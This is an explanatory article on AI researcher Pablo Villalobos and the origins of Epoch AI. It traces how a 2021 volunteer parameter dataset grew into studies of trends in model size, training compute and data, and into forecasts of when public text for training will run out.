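# Pablo Villalobos and the Founding and Early Research Agenda of Epoch AI

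## How a 2021 dataset of AI models led to Epoch

Pablo Villalobos is an AI researcher and one of the seven founding members of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI systems and uses trends in that data to forecast how AI will develop. He has degrees in mathematics and computer science from the Complutense University of Madrid and used to be a software engineer, according to his staff page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he now works.

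Epoch AI was founded in 2022 under the name Epoch. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, tests new models and studies AI's effect on the economy. *Making sense of AI*, its account of itself, traces this work to a group of volunteers who began collecting data in 2021 on machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples. Villalobos was in the group from the start, and for a while he and Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch's chief executive, seem to have made up most of it.

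### What the volunteers were counting

The figures covered the measurable inputs used to train AI models. Most modern AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. Training means running the formula on examples, called training data, and making small changes to the parameters until the output improves. A language model's training data is text, which researchers measure in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

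Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) describes one such operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Compute tends to rise with the other two inputs, model size and data, because a larger model generally needs more operations to process each token, and more data means more tokens to process.

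These quantities are worth collecting because they largely predict how well a model will perform. A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's error to its parameters, data and training compute. In another interview, Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, Sevilla described technical measures of performance as improving in a straight line while the inputs grow exponentially. Researchers therefore often count inputs in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Going from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP is two OOMs. They also express growth as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by about 3.6/T OOMs a year, so one that doubles yearly grows by 0.3 OOMs a year.

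### The parameter dataset

According to Henshall's (2024) *Time* profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, Sevilla returned to his old high school during his first year at the Complutense to give a talk on rationality and AI, and Villalobos was a student in the audience. Sevilla finished a five-year double degree in 2019, so the talk was probably around 2014 or 2015. In 2020 he began a PhD at the University of Aberdeen. By his own account, he noticed while stuck indoors during the pandemic that nobody was systematically analysing trends in machine learning, and he and Villalobos started going through academic papers in their spare time.

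The earliest documents show that Sevilla and Villalobos started with parameter counts, a narrower project than the recording of compute and data that Henshall describes. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, a question posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Sevilla wrote that "Pablo Villalobos and I" had been compiling parameter counts for notable systems. They had passed 100 entries and believed theirs was the largest collection of its kind. The post must predate June 2021, when the published dataset had 139 entries. Sevilla conceded that model size was "hardly the most important metric" and that compute and dataset size interested them more, but parameters were particularly easy to estimate. Their immediate target was one system a year for each main domain, such as language or vision, from 2000 to 2020. Volunteers would give an hour a week, and anyone was qualified who could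 work out the number of parameters in a common type of image-recognition network from a description of its design.

The question is also the earliest evidence that Villalobos took part in the project. It comes from a collaborator at the time, so it is better evidence than a later recollection, but it does not show how the two divided the work.

In June 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the results as *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which Epoch now hosts on its website. The dataset covered 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. They chose the systems by what they called a subjective standard of notability, based on citations (more than 1,000), awards such as paper of the year, and whether later work treated a paper as seminal. When a paper described several versions of a model, they usually recorded the main one or the largest.

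They acknowledged that the sample leaned towards academic papers, since companies publish less about commercial systems, and towards recent work, papers in English, and vision, language and games. It also favoured systems that the three personally found interesting and papers that stated the parameter count, particularly those about models built to test how large a model could get. They warned that parameter counts are hard to compare across designs, because some models use far less compute per parameter than others. They expected to have made mistakes, and offered $5 for each error found or system added, up to a total of $600.

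From this "biased and noisy dataset" they drew weak support for two hypotheses. One concerned the deep learning revolution of 2011–2012, when neural networks with many layers began to displace other methods. Model size did not jump in any domain in those years. They took this to suggest that no algorithmic breakthrough set off the revolution, and that machine learning had been improving steadily until it caught up with its rivals. That inference is shaky because a better algorithm doesn't need a larger model, so steady growth in model size cannot rule out a breakthrough. In its next paper (February 2022), the group did find that growth in training compute sped up around 2010.

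The other hypothesis was that language models had broken from the trend somewhere between 2016 and 2018 and had grown much faster since. The article gives two different figures for how much faster. Its summary has a doubling time of 4 to 8 months, and so does one of its detailed findings, while another finding, an "eyeball estimate" of the slope, has 3 to 5 months. In yearly terms:

| Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
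|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, 2000 to 2016–2018 | 18 to 24 months | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Language, after 2016–2018 (summary) | 4 to 8 months | 2.8 to 8 times | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| Language, after 2016–2018 (eyeball estimate) | 3 to 5 months | 5.3 to 16 times | 0.7 to 1.2 |

The gap matters for extrapolation. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months multiplies model size by 8, and a doubling time of three months multiplies it by 256. All the figures show that the growth of language models had sped up a great deal. But the sampling would exaggerate this acceleration if it favored papers about deliberately enormous models, since those were probably mostly recent papers about language.

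The three did not settle on a cause. They thought people might simply have noticed the advantages of larger models, or that new designs such as the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, might have increased the benefits of size. They also wondered why vision models were so much smaller than language models, and suggested a shortage of training data as one possible reason. Villalobos later led Epoch's studies of whether training data would run out, but this earlier suggestion was one of several in an article with three authors, and nothing ties it to him in particular.

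Villalobos is the first author of a later article from the same line of work, Villalobos and Sevilla's *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*. It describes a range of sizes that few models fell into. Models competing with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, were above this gap, and the rest were below it. The proposed explanation is that researchers have an incentive to build the cheapest model that beats the previous ones. The first author has usually done most of the work, so this article is somewhat stronger evidence of Villalobos's own contribution than the 2021 article, where he is second of three authors.

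### From volunteers to an organisation

In 2021 the project had little or no budget. Sevilla had a European Marie Curie grant, but it was for a PhD on how to explain the reasoning of Bayesian networks, a type of probabilistic model. The June article mentions no funding for Villalobos or Cerón, but it thanks effective altruists in Spain for giving projects of this kind a place to get started. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them worry about the risks of advanced AI.

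The article ended with an invitation to collaborate, and Sevilla (2021), in *[Link post] Parameter counts in Machine Learning*, repeated it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 July. The post presented the work as a good first project for people curious about scaling laws. Recruits would attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter what they found in a spreadsheet.

More people joined the project, and by early 2022 the group was asking users to cite the dataset under nine names: Sevilla, Villalobos, Cerón, Matthew Burtell, Lennart Heim, Amogh Nanjajjar, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn. Six of the nine became founding members of Epoch, though Cerón, who had co-written the first article, did not. A later cover sheet for the data, Epoch's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), lists twenty people, with Sevilla still first and Villalobos second.

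There are two accounts of how the work came to be funded. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that the dataset was one of several small investigations during the PhD, and that it grew as publications came out and others asked to join. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker whose causes include the risks of advanced AI, then made him an offer to help develop its own models of AI (presumably forecasting models). Sevilla accepted, and Open Philanthropy also gave him some funding to continue the side projects. In Henshall's account, Sevilla was encouraged by the enthusiastic response to the February 2022 paper and went looking for donors himself. Both accounts may well be true of different moments. Henshall's chronology is loose elsewhere too. He writes that Sevilla paused the PhD and then called for volunteers, but the call went out in July 2021 and Sevilla, in *cv*, dates the pause to 2022.

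In April 2022 the group held its first retreat. According to a photo caption in Henshall's profile, the members decided there to form an organisation, and they picked the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll.

Epoch launched publicly on 27 June 2022, when *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a founding team of seven: Sevilla, Besiroglu, Heim, Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Hobbhahn and Ho. All but Infante-Roldán, a software developer, were among the nine people named on the dataset. The team planned to analyse trends in machine learning and build forecasting models, and to hire two to four full-time staff that summer on salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with its own AI governance team, acted as fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a younger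 project, so that the project can start work without first setting up its own legal entity.

The money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $1,960,000 for general support in June 2022, according to its *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. This is the earliest entry in Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists the donor under its present name, Coefficient Giving. The list omits donations below $70,000 and would not cover money that went to Sevilla before Epoch existed, so the earlier funding for the side projects does not appear there. The launch announcement also describes Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and one of its researchers, Tom Davidson, advised Epoch.

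When a reader of the announcement asked how Epoch weighed the possible harms of publishing, Sevilla replied that any member of staff could object to a planned paper or post. The group would then discuss the objection and ask trusted partners for advice if it could not agree. Villalobos, as a member of staff, therefore had a say over what Epoch published. Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations of this kind, none of which had led to a substantive change. He did not name the people who had raised the concerns, so it is unclear whether Villalobos was one of them.

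### Founding member, founder and director

Villalobos can be called a founding member of Epoch because the launch announcement includes him in the founding team and lists him second of five in its byline. It does not call him Epoch's founder or head, and other sources use those words only for Sevilla. Henshall writes that Sevilla founded Epoch and describes Villalobos as its "first volunteer-employee", which conveys both his early arrival and his subordinate position. Sevilla's CV gives his role as "Director & Co-Founder" from 2022 and lists the Open Philanthropy grant among his awards. Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* now describes him as "co-founder and Chief Executive Officer".

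"Co-founder" implies at least one other founder, but none of these pages names one. Epoch's own history is less specific and credits the founding to "the group". The page for the article on the parameter gap has biographies of both Sevilla and Villalobos. Sevilla's calls him "co-founder and director", while Villalobos's covers his education, his time as a software engineer and his research interests but gives no title. GovAI describes Villalobos as a former researcher at Epoch.

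The launch announcement on Epoch's website lists Villalobos as "Staff Researcher", but its short biographies date from after the June 2022 launch. The current version places Heim at the RAND Corporation, while an older copy from Epoch's previous web address places Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI and includes several people who were not among the seven founding members. Villalobos is "Staff Researcher" in both, so he evidently held that title for some time after the launch. The text posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on launch day gives no job titles, even for Sevilla.

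## The agenda: forecasting AI from its inputs

Epoch's mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive. In the launch announcement, Sevilla and colleagues used the term for AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. The agenda had two parts. The first was to analyse trends in machine learning by gathering data on the previous two decades, explaining it and extrapolating from it. The second was to build quantitative models, using techniques from economics and statistics, to predict when and how fast advanced AI would come.

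The team intended each part to inform the other. Trend analysis supplies the inputs a forecasting model needs, such as the growth rate of training compute, and building the model shows which trends matter most. Suppose some capability needs 1,000 times more compute than the largest training run so far. If compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, developers will reach that level in five years. At 0.4 OOMs a year, they will need seven and a half, so the growth rate is worth measuring accurately.

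The modelling work began with other people's forecasts. By the launch, Anson Ho had published guides to two of them, including Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, then projected when somebody could afford that much compute.

The announcement doesn't argue for this approach at any length, but the group's papers and interviews imply a chain of reasoning:

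1. Researchers can measure the inputs to AI systems.
2. Those inputs grow along regular trends.
3. The inputs predict how well a system performs.
4. Extrapolating the inputs therefore says something about when new capabilities will arrive.

The group studied parameters first, then compute, then data.

### Parameters

Parameter counts are easy to obtain but not always comparable between models, as a reader pointed out in 2021 under the LessWrong question in which Sevilla asked for volunteers. Some models use a "mixture of experts", a network made of many sub-networks, called experts, that runs only a few of them on any one input. The reader's example was Google's Switch, which by the reader's rough figures had 1.3 trillion parameters but used perhaps 20 billion at a time. GPT-3 used nearly all of its 175 billion. The reader suggested that plotting compute would help correct for this. Sevilla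 agreed and asked whether Switch's parameters were weaker because of their lower numerical precision or because of the sparse design. The reader replied that it was the sparse design.

A reader of the June 2021 article also found that the plotting software had fitted exponential curves to the raw parameter counts, which gave a few very large recent models too much influence on the trend lines. The group refitted the trends to the logarithms of the counts and revised its eyeball estimates, which may be why the article gives two different doubling times for language models.

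Villalobos, Sevilla and four co-authors returned to model size in their July 2022 paper on the parameter gap. By then they had data on 238 models. Model size grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year up to 2018, doubling about every 39 months. From 2018 to 2022 it grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every four months, assuming a single trend. That assumption is doubtful because publication date explains only 31% of the variation in log size in the later period, compared with 62% in the earlier one.

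They preferred to split the recent models into two clusters. Since 2020 there had been many models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. Below this gap, model size grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Above it, they found no trend. An apparent decline in the size of the largest language models disappeared when they removed Switch and another early mixture-of-experts model.

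To test whether the gap could be an accident, they modelled the logarithm of model size as a straight line over time plus random noise, simulated 238 models with the real publication dates, and recorded the widest gap. They did this 10,000 times and put the probability of a gap as wide as the observed one at around 1 in 100,000. That figure is hard to rely on because 10,000 runs cannot directly measure a probability so small, and the simulation assumed one steady trend where their own data showed a break. For language models alone, the probability was 0.02. The gap was probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the first figure suggests.

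They then tested five explanations:

- **Supercomputers.** Derek Jones, who first spotted the gap, had suggested that very large models require specially built computers. But developers had trained most models on both sides of the gap on chips that anyone could rent.
- **Memory during training.** A single server could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to be split across servers, at a fixed cost in engineering, so a developer who paid that cost might as well build something much larger. The threshold exists, but the practitioners they wrote to did not mention it as a major factor.
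- **Memory during use.** One chip could run a model of 20 billion parameters but not one of 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Other projects that also wanted to widen access built models of 175 billion or more anyway.
- **Unequal budgets.** Companies can afford larger models than universities can. This doesn't explain why the companies, which also built many small models, built none of middling size.
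- **Competition with GPT-3.** GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so a rival had to be at least as large or have some new insight, while smaller models served other purposes. This had the best support, but it predicts a gap after every big jump in size, and none had followed an earlier jump in 2013.

They expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it did. Epoch AI's later list of language models includes LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, both from early 2023, and Yi-34B, from November 2023. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

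The growth in model size did not last either. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters but its successor, GPT-4o, had only about 200 billion. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's size, so Erdil inferred it from the model's speed and price and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. One reason for the reversal was overtraining, which means training a model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size, usually to make it cheaper to run. Compute-optimal training divides a fixed compute budget between model size and data to minimize error. Erdil calculated that if models had kept growing after GPT-4 as fast as they had between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Models instead improved while shrinking, so parameter counts turned out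 to be a poor basis for forecasts.

### Compute

Total compute is a better measure because it counts the operations a model performs in training, but developers often don't publish it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to work it out. Villalobos is not one of the guide's five authors. A summary by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues lists them and gives the formulas.

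One method counts operations:

compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

Each connection in the network takes one multiplication and one addition, which gives the factor of 2. The factor of 3 covers running the network forwards and then working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much computing. In a standard language model, the number of connections is roughly the number of parameters, so the formula reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 5.8 × 10^23 in Epoch's database.

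The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. For example, OpenAI's ImageGPT took 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

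That assumption is the weak point, because in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (February 2022) the group often assumed 10% and sometimes had to guess which chip the developers had used. Epoch AI's guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. Using 10% where 30% is right gives a third of the correct figure, an error equal to about ten months of growth at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. That hardly affects a trend over decades but could distort one over two or three years. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that the group had applied both methods to some of the models and that the results agreed. The estimates cover only the final training run, since developers rarely report how much compute they used in earlier experiments.

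The paper itself is by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The full author list is Sevilla, Heim, Ho, Besiroglu, Hobbhahn and Villalobos, in that order, so it is weaker evidence of Villalobos's influence than the paper on model size. From 123 milestone systems they drew three trends:

- **1952 to 2010:** compute doubled about every 21 months. This roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sevilla's reading was that researchers were buying better computers without spending more.
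- **2010 to 2022:** compute doubled about every six months, because developers were now spending more as well.
- **Late 2015 to 2022:** a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. They used about 100 times more compute than other models of their time, but their compute doubled only every ten months.

An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, while another researcher had found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend.

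Their own third trend was the weakest. It rested on 16 models that they had picked by intuition before finding a statistical criterion that fitted the choice, and they admitted that they were not confident in the distinction. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI adopted a simpler definition, which counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten for compute when it came out. Compute for these models had grown by about 4.2 times a year since 2018, much faster than a ten-month doubling time implies. That figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, and including them lowers it to 3.3. When a reader suggested in 2021 that trends be fitted only to record-setting models, Sevilla had already warned that a single early outlier can change the result completely.

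The six-month doubling time has held up well. The update found that compute for notable models in general grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. It also tested the trend by extrapolating from GPT-3 in 2020 at a factor of 4 a year. This gives 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, compared with Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. But the growth rate was estimated partly from the models it was used to predict. Data from before GPT-3 would have given a rate between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, which predicts about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. The GPT-4 estimate falls inside that range, but the range spans nearly a factor of nine.

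### Data

In September 2022 Epoch published a study of the training datasets of about 200 models. Dataset size is harder to define than compute. Counting bytes would overstate the information in high-resolution images and video, so the group counted unique data points: words for language, images for vision, and time steps for games. This method can understate the information in detailed images, since a thumbnail counts as much as a detailed photograph. It also makes the sizes of language and vision datasets impossible to compare.

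Language datasets had grown by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year since 1990, and vision datasets by 0.11. (The study's summary table has slightly lower figures, 0.22 and 0.09.) At 0.23, the size of language datasets multiplied by about 1.7 each year and doubled about every 16 months. Compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which multiplied it by about 4 each year and doubled it every six months. Over a decade, those rates multiply language data by about 200 and compute by a million.

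The group suspected that language datasets had been growing faster since 2014, but with only 79 language models it was not confident. Later figures suggest that it was right:

| Input | Historical growth | Latest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.6 OOMs a year, doubling in 6 months (2010–2022) | 0.7 OOMs a year, doubling in 5.2 months (frontier language models since 2020) |
| Language data | 0.23 OOMs a year, doubling in 16 months (1990–2022) | 0.57 OOMs a year, doubling in about 6 months |

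The latest compute figure is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The latest data figure is converted from the growth rate of 3.7 times a year that Epoch AI reports alongside its list of language models, which covers 2010 to August 2025. Part of the speed-up in data may therefore come from leaving out the slower decades before 2010.

Because compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, growth in parameters and growth in data, measured in OOMs, should add up to growth in compute. If compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year and data by 0.57, only about 0.13 is left for parameters. This is a rough check because the periods don't match exactly, but it fits Erdil's account that developers put their extra compute into data instead of model size. That shift also made the supply of data a more pressing question, which *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla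 and colleagues, 2022) addressed two months after the dataset study.

### From inputs to dates

Forecasting compute is useful only if compute predicts what AI systems can do. In its 2024 update, Epoch called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. Most of the rest presumably came from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Sevilla had estimated in the Hear This Idea interview that compute and algorithms contributed about equally. Under either estimate, a forecaster has to project algorithmic progress separately.

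Sudden jumps in ability also make forecasting difficult. Sevilla gave the example of a vision system that has to recognise a picture of a cat. Its answer changes from wrong to right all at once, but the probability it assigns to "cat" may have been rising smoothly, and a forecaster could have followed that instead. Sevilla left open how often such a smooth measure exists, and whether the abilities that matter most to society will arrive smoothly.

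The recent acceleration in AI progress is harder to reconcile with forecasting from inputs. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into a single score. According to Epoch's November 2026 figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this ability, the rate is 6 points a year. Someone who had perfectly predicted the growth of training compute from mid-2024, and assumed it would produce as much progress as before, would have expected less than half the improvement that followed.

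Compute cannot keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Soon after the February 2022 paper, the group published what Sevilla called a "rather naive model", in which hardware improved at a constant rate and spending grew until companies could no longer afford it. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing by 2.5 times a year, half the rate for frontier training runs. The largest runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while they use a rising share of it or last longer. According to Epoch AI, the leading companies may capture a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production.

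### The worry about hype

Publishing these trends might also speed them up. Two days after the launch, a commenter, ofer, pointed out that the announcement linked to "The blessings of scale", an article in *The Economist* that featured Epoch's work. The commenter wrote that analyses of transformative AI could be very useful, but that getting more people excited about scaling up models could do harm.

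Sevilla answered partly by pointing to Epoch's internal review of planned publications. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately, and he could think of at least three cases in which the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Outsiders could not check this, and Sevilla did not welcome questions about it. He argued that asking an organisation whether it has secret projects is bad policy because the organisation might have to lie.

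Sevilla also defended openness in general, arguing that people worried about AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters and would benefit from seeing the best guesses of those who studied scaling closely. Large companies already had huge incentives to invest, so talking about scaling was unlikely to make them invest much more. Google, at least, was reading Epoch's work. Hear This Idea's host noted that the compute report was the first citation in the announcement of Google's chatbot, Bard. But Google was building large models well before Epoch existed, so the citation is not evidence that the report changed the company's plans.

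## Data as a limit on AI progress

Before 2022, developers of language models had little reason to worry about running out of text, because they used extra compute mainly to make models larger. They followed a 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind's Gopher was 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

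### Chinchilla and its implications

In March 2022, a DeepMind team showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) that such models were much too large for the compute spent on them. The team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for the combination with the lowest error at each compute budget. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. In practice, this means about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

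In 2022, DeepMind researchers proposed that a language model's parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. They tested this rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60%.

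The rule meant that large models needed huge amounts of text. A model of GPT-3's size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues called for more work on collecting datasets, and suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was good.

Later that year, a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argued in the forum essay "chinchilla's wild implications" that high-quality data would soon become the bottleneck. Villalobos and colleagues cite the essay at the start of the background to their own forecast. They added an estimate of when this would happen by comparing the growing demand for data with the estimated supply.

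### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos is the first of six authors of the October 2022 paper. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected demand in two ways:

- **Historical projection.** They extended the past growth of training datasets, using the study that Villalobos and Anson Ho had published that September.
- **Compute projection.** They took Epoch's forecast of available compute and used the Chinchilla rule to work out how much data it would call for. They added this version because compute had grown unusually fast in the past decade and might not keep doing so.

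They then estimated three stocks of data. For low-quality text (roughly anything people write online), they built several rough models. One multiplied the number of internet users by an assumed 10,000 to 100,000 words a year each. Others started from recorded speech, large platforms, the number of indexed websites, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Villalobos and his co-authors estimated the stock of high-quality text by counting the words in books, scientific papers and computer code, which came to between 1.5 and 7 trillion. These sources made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality data in existing datasets, so the researchers scaled the total up to account for the rest.

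Some of the inputs were very uncertain. In the appendix, the estimate of the number of books published each year comes with the comment "But I don't trust this estimate." The singular "I" suggests that one person drafted that passage, possibly Villalobos, as first author, but the paper doesn't identify who wrote it.

The third stock was images, from video and social media. They had spent less time on it and regarded the results as lower bounds.

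Finally, they worked out when each projection of demand would exceed each stock. The table gives the median dates with 90% intervals, in decimal years, so 2024.5 is mid-2024.

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
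| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but they called their own assumptions unrealistic. They had assumed that current trends would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. They estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. That figure is the geometric mean of estimates from some of Epoch's staff, not an output of the model.

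### Why the date moved

In June 2024 the same six people published a revision, which the machine learning conference ICML accepted as a position paper. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, replaced the two text stocks with a single "effective stock" of public text written by humans. They estimated it as follows:

1. **Count the pages.** They looked up 100 words of known frequency on Google and used the number of results to infer the size of its index. The answer was about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
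2. **Convert pages to tokens.** An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, this gave a median of 510 trillion tokens.
3. **Remove poor text.** Experiments with filtering suggested that 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, was good enough to train on.
4. **Allow for repetition.** A model can learn from the same text several times, which they took to be worth up to about five times as much data.

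The estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This total counts repeated readings of the same text. The distinct text comes to about 100 trillion tokens (20% of 510 trillion), which a model would read roughly three times.

The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens, and language model datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues again combined the historical trend with a projection based on compute. They estimated an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

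The projected date for running out of high-quality text moved from 2024 to 2028, mostly because of new findings about supply. In 2022 Villalobos and his colleagues had treated high-quality data as a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books, and estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models could usefully train on the same data more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, a little below the new central estimate but within its interval.

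The 2022 forecast was roughly right about how fast datasets would grow but badly wrong about how much usable text existed. Datasets did reach 10 trillion tokens around 2024, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

### How much compute uses up the stock

The 2024 paper's figures can be checked with the approximation from the previous section, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens:

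C ≈ 6 × N × D

With 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20. Substituting this gives C ≈ 6D²/20, and therefore

D ≈ √(20C/6)

For C = 5 × 10^28 FLOP, D is about 4.1 × 10^14 tokens (roughly 400 trillion). Villalobos and colleagues give the same two figures for 2028. Training on their central estimate of 300 trillion tokens would take only 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. This difference matters less than it seems, because compute growing fourfold each year covers it in about five months.

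These figures assume compute-optimal training, but a developer who expects heavy use of a model has reason to overtrain it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would cut total compute by 28%.

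Villalobos and colleagues measure overtraining by the ratio of tokens to parameters. A model overtrained by a factor of k has 20k tokens per parameter, so the formula becomes C ≈ 6D²/(20k). The compute needed to use up a given stock falls in proportion to k. For 400 trillion tokens:

| Overtraining | Parameters | Training compute | Date in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP | 2028 |
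| 5 times | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 2027 |
| 100 times | 200 billion | 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2025 |

The dates fit the formula, because if compute grows fourfold each year, a run one-fifth the size comes a little over a year earlier, and a run one-hundredth the size comes more than three years earlier.

A model that is "five times overtrained" uses only √5, or about 2.2, times as much data as a Chinchilla-style model with the same compute budget, because it is also smaller. The largest version of Llama 3 at the time had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, which makes it about 11 times overtrained. A Chinchilla-style model would have used 4.6 trillion tokens with the same compute, so Llama 3 used about 3.3 times as much data.

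The 100-fold case came from a simplified model of a profit-maximising developer, with particular assumptions about how demand responds to price and quality. In that case, the stock could have run out by 2025, but Villalobos and colleagues did not present this as the most likely outcome.

### Other sources of data

The forecast counts only public text, but companies also hold private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps each contain on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that using all this text would delay the data shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone would do so, because training on private messages would seriously violate privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and competing companies control it.

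Villalobos told Jones (2024), in the *Nature* feature *The AI revolution is running out of data*, that a tenfold increase in the stock of data "only buys you around three years of scaling". Demand that rises by a factor of 2.4 a year grows tenfold in 2.6 years, so the forecast can hold even if the estimated stock is far off.

Jones reports that by 2024 website owners had restricted crawlers' access to 20% to 33% of the tokens in the best and most used web sources, up from less than 3% a year earlier. Losing a third of the stock of data would bring forward the projected date when training data runs out by only about six months.

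Images and video are harder to assess because the estimate depends on a judgment about how much text an image is equivalent to. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30 tokens, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred. On that basis, they estimated that the world's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. The video figure looks too low by their own assumptions. Ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours a minute, with 30 tokens a second and YouTube holding 7% of all video, comes to about 4,000 trillion. But correcting a threefold error would add little more than a year.

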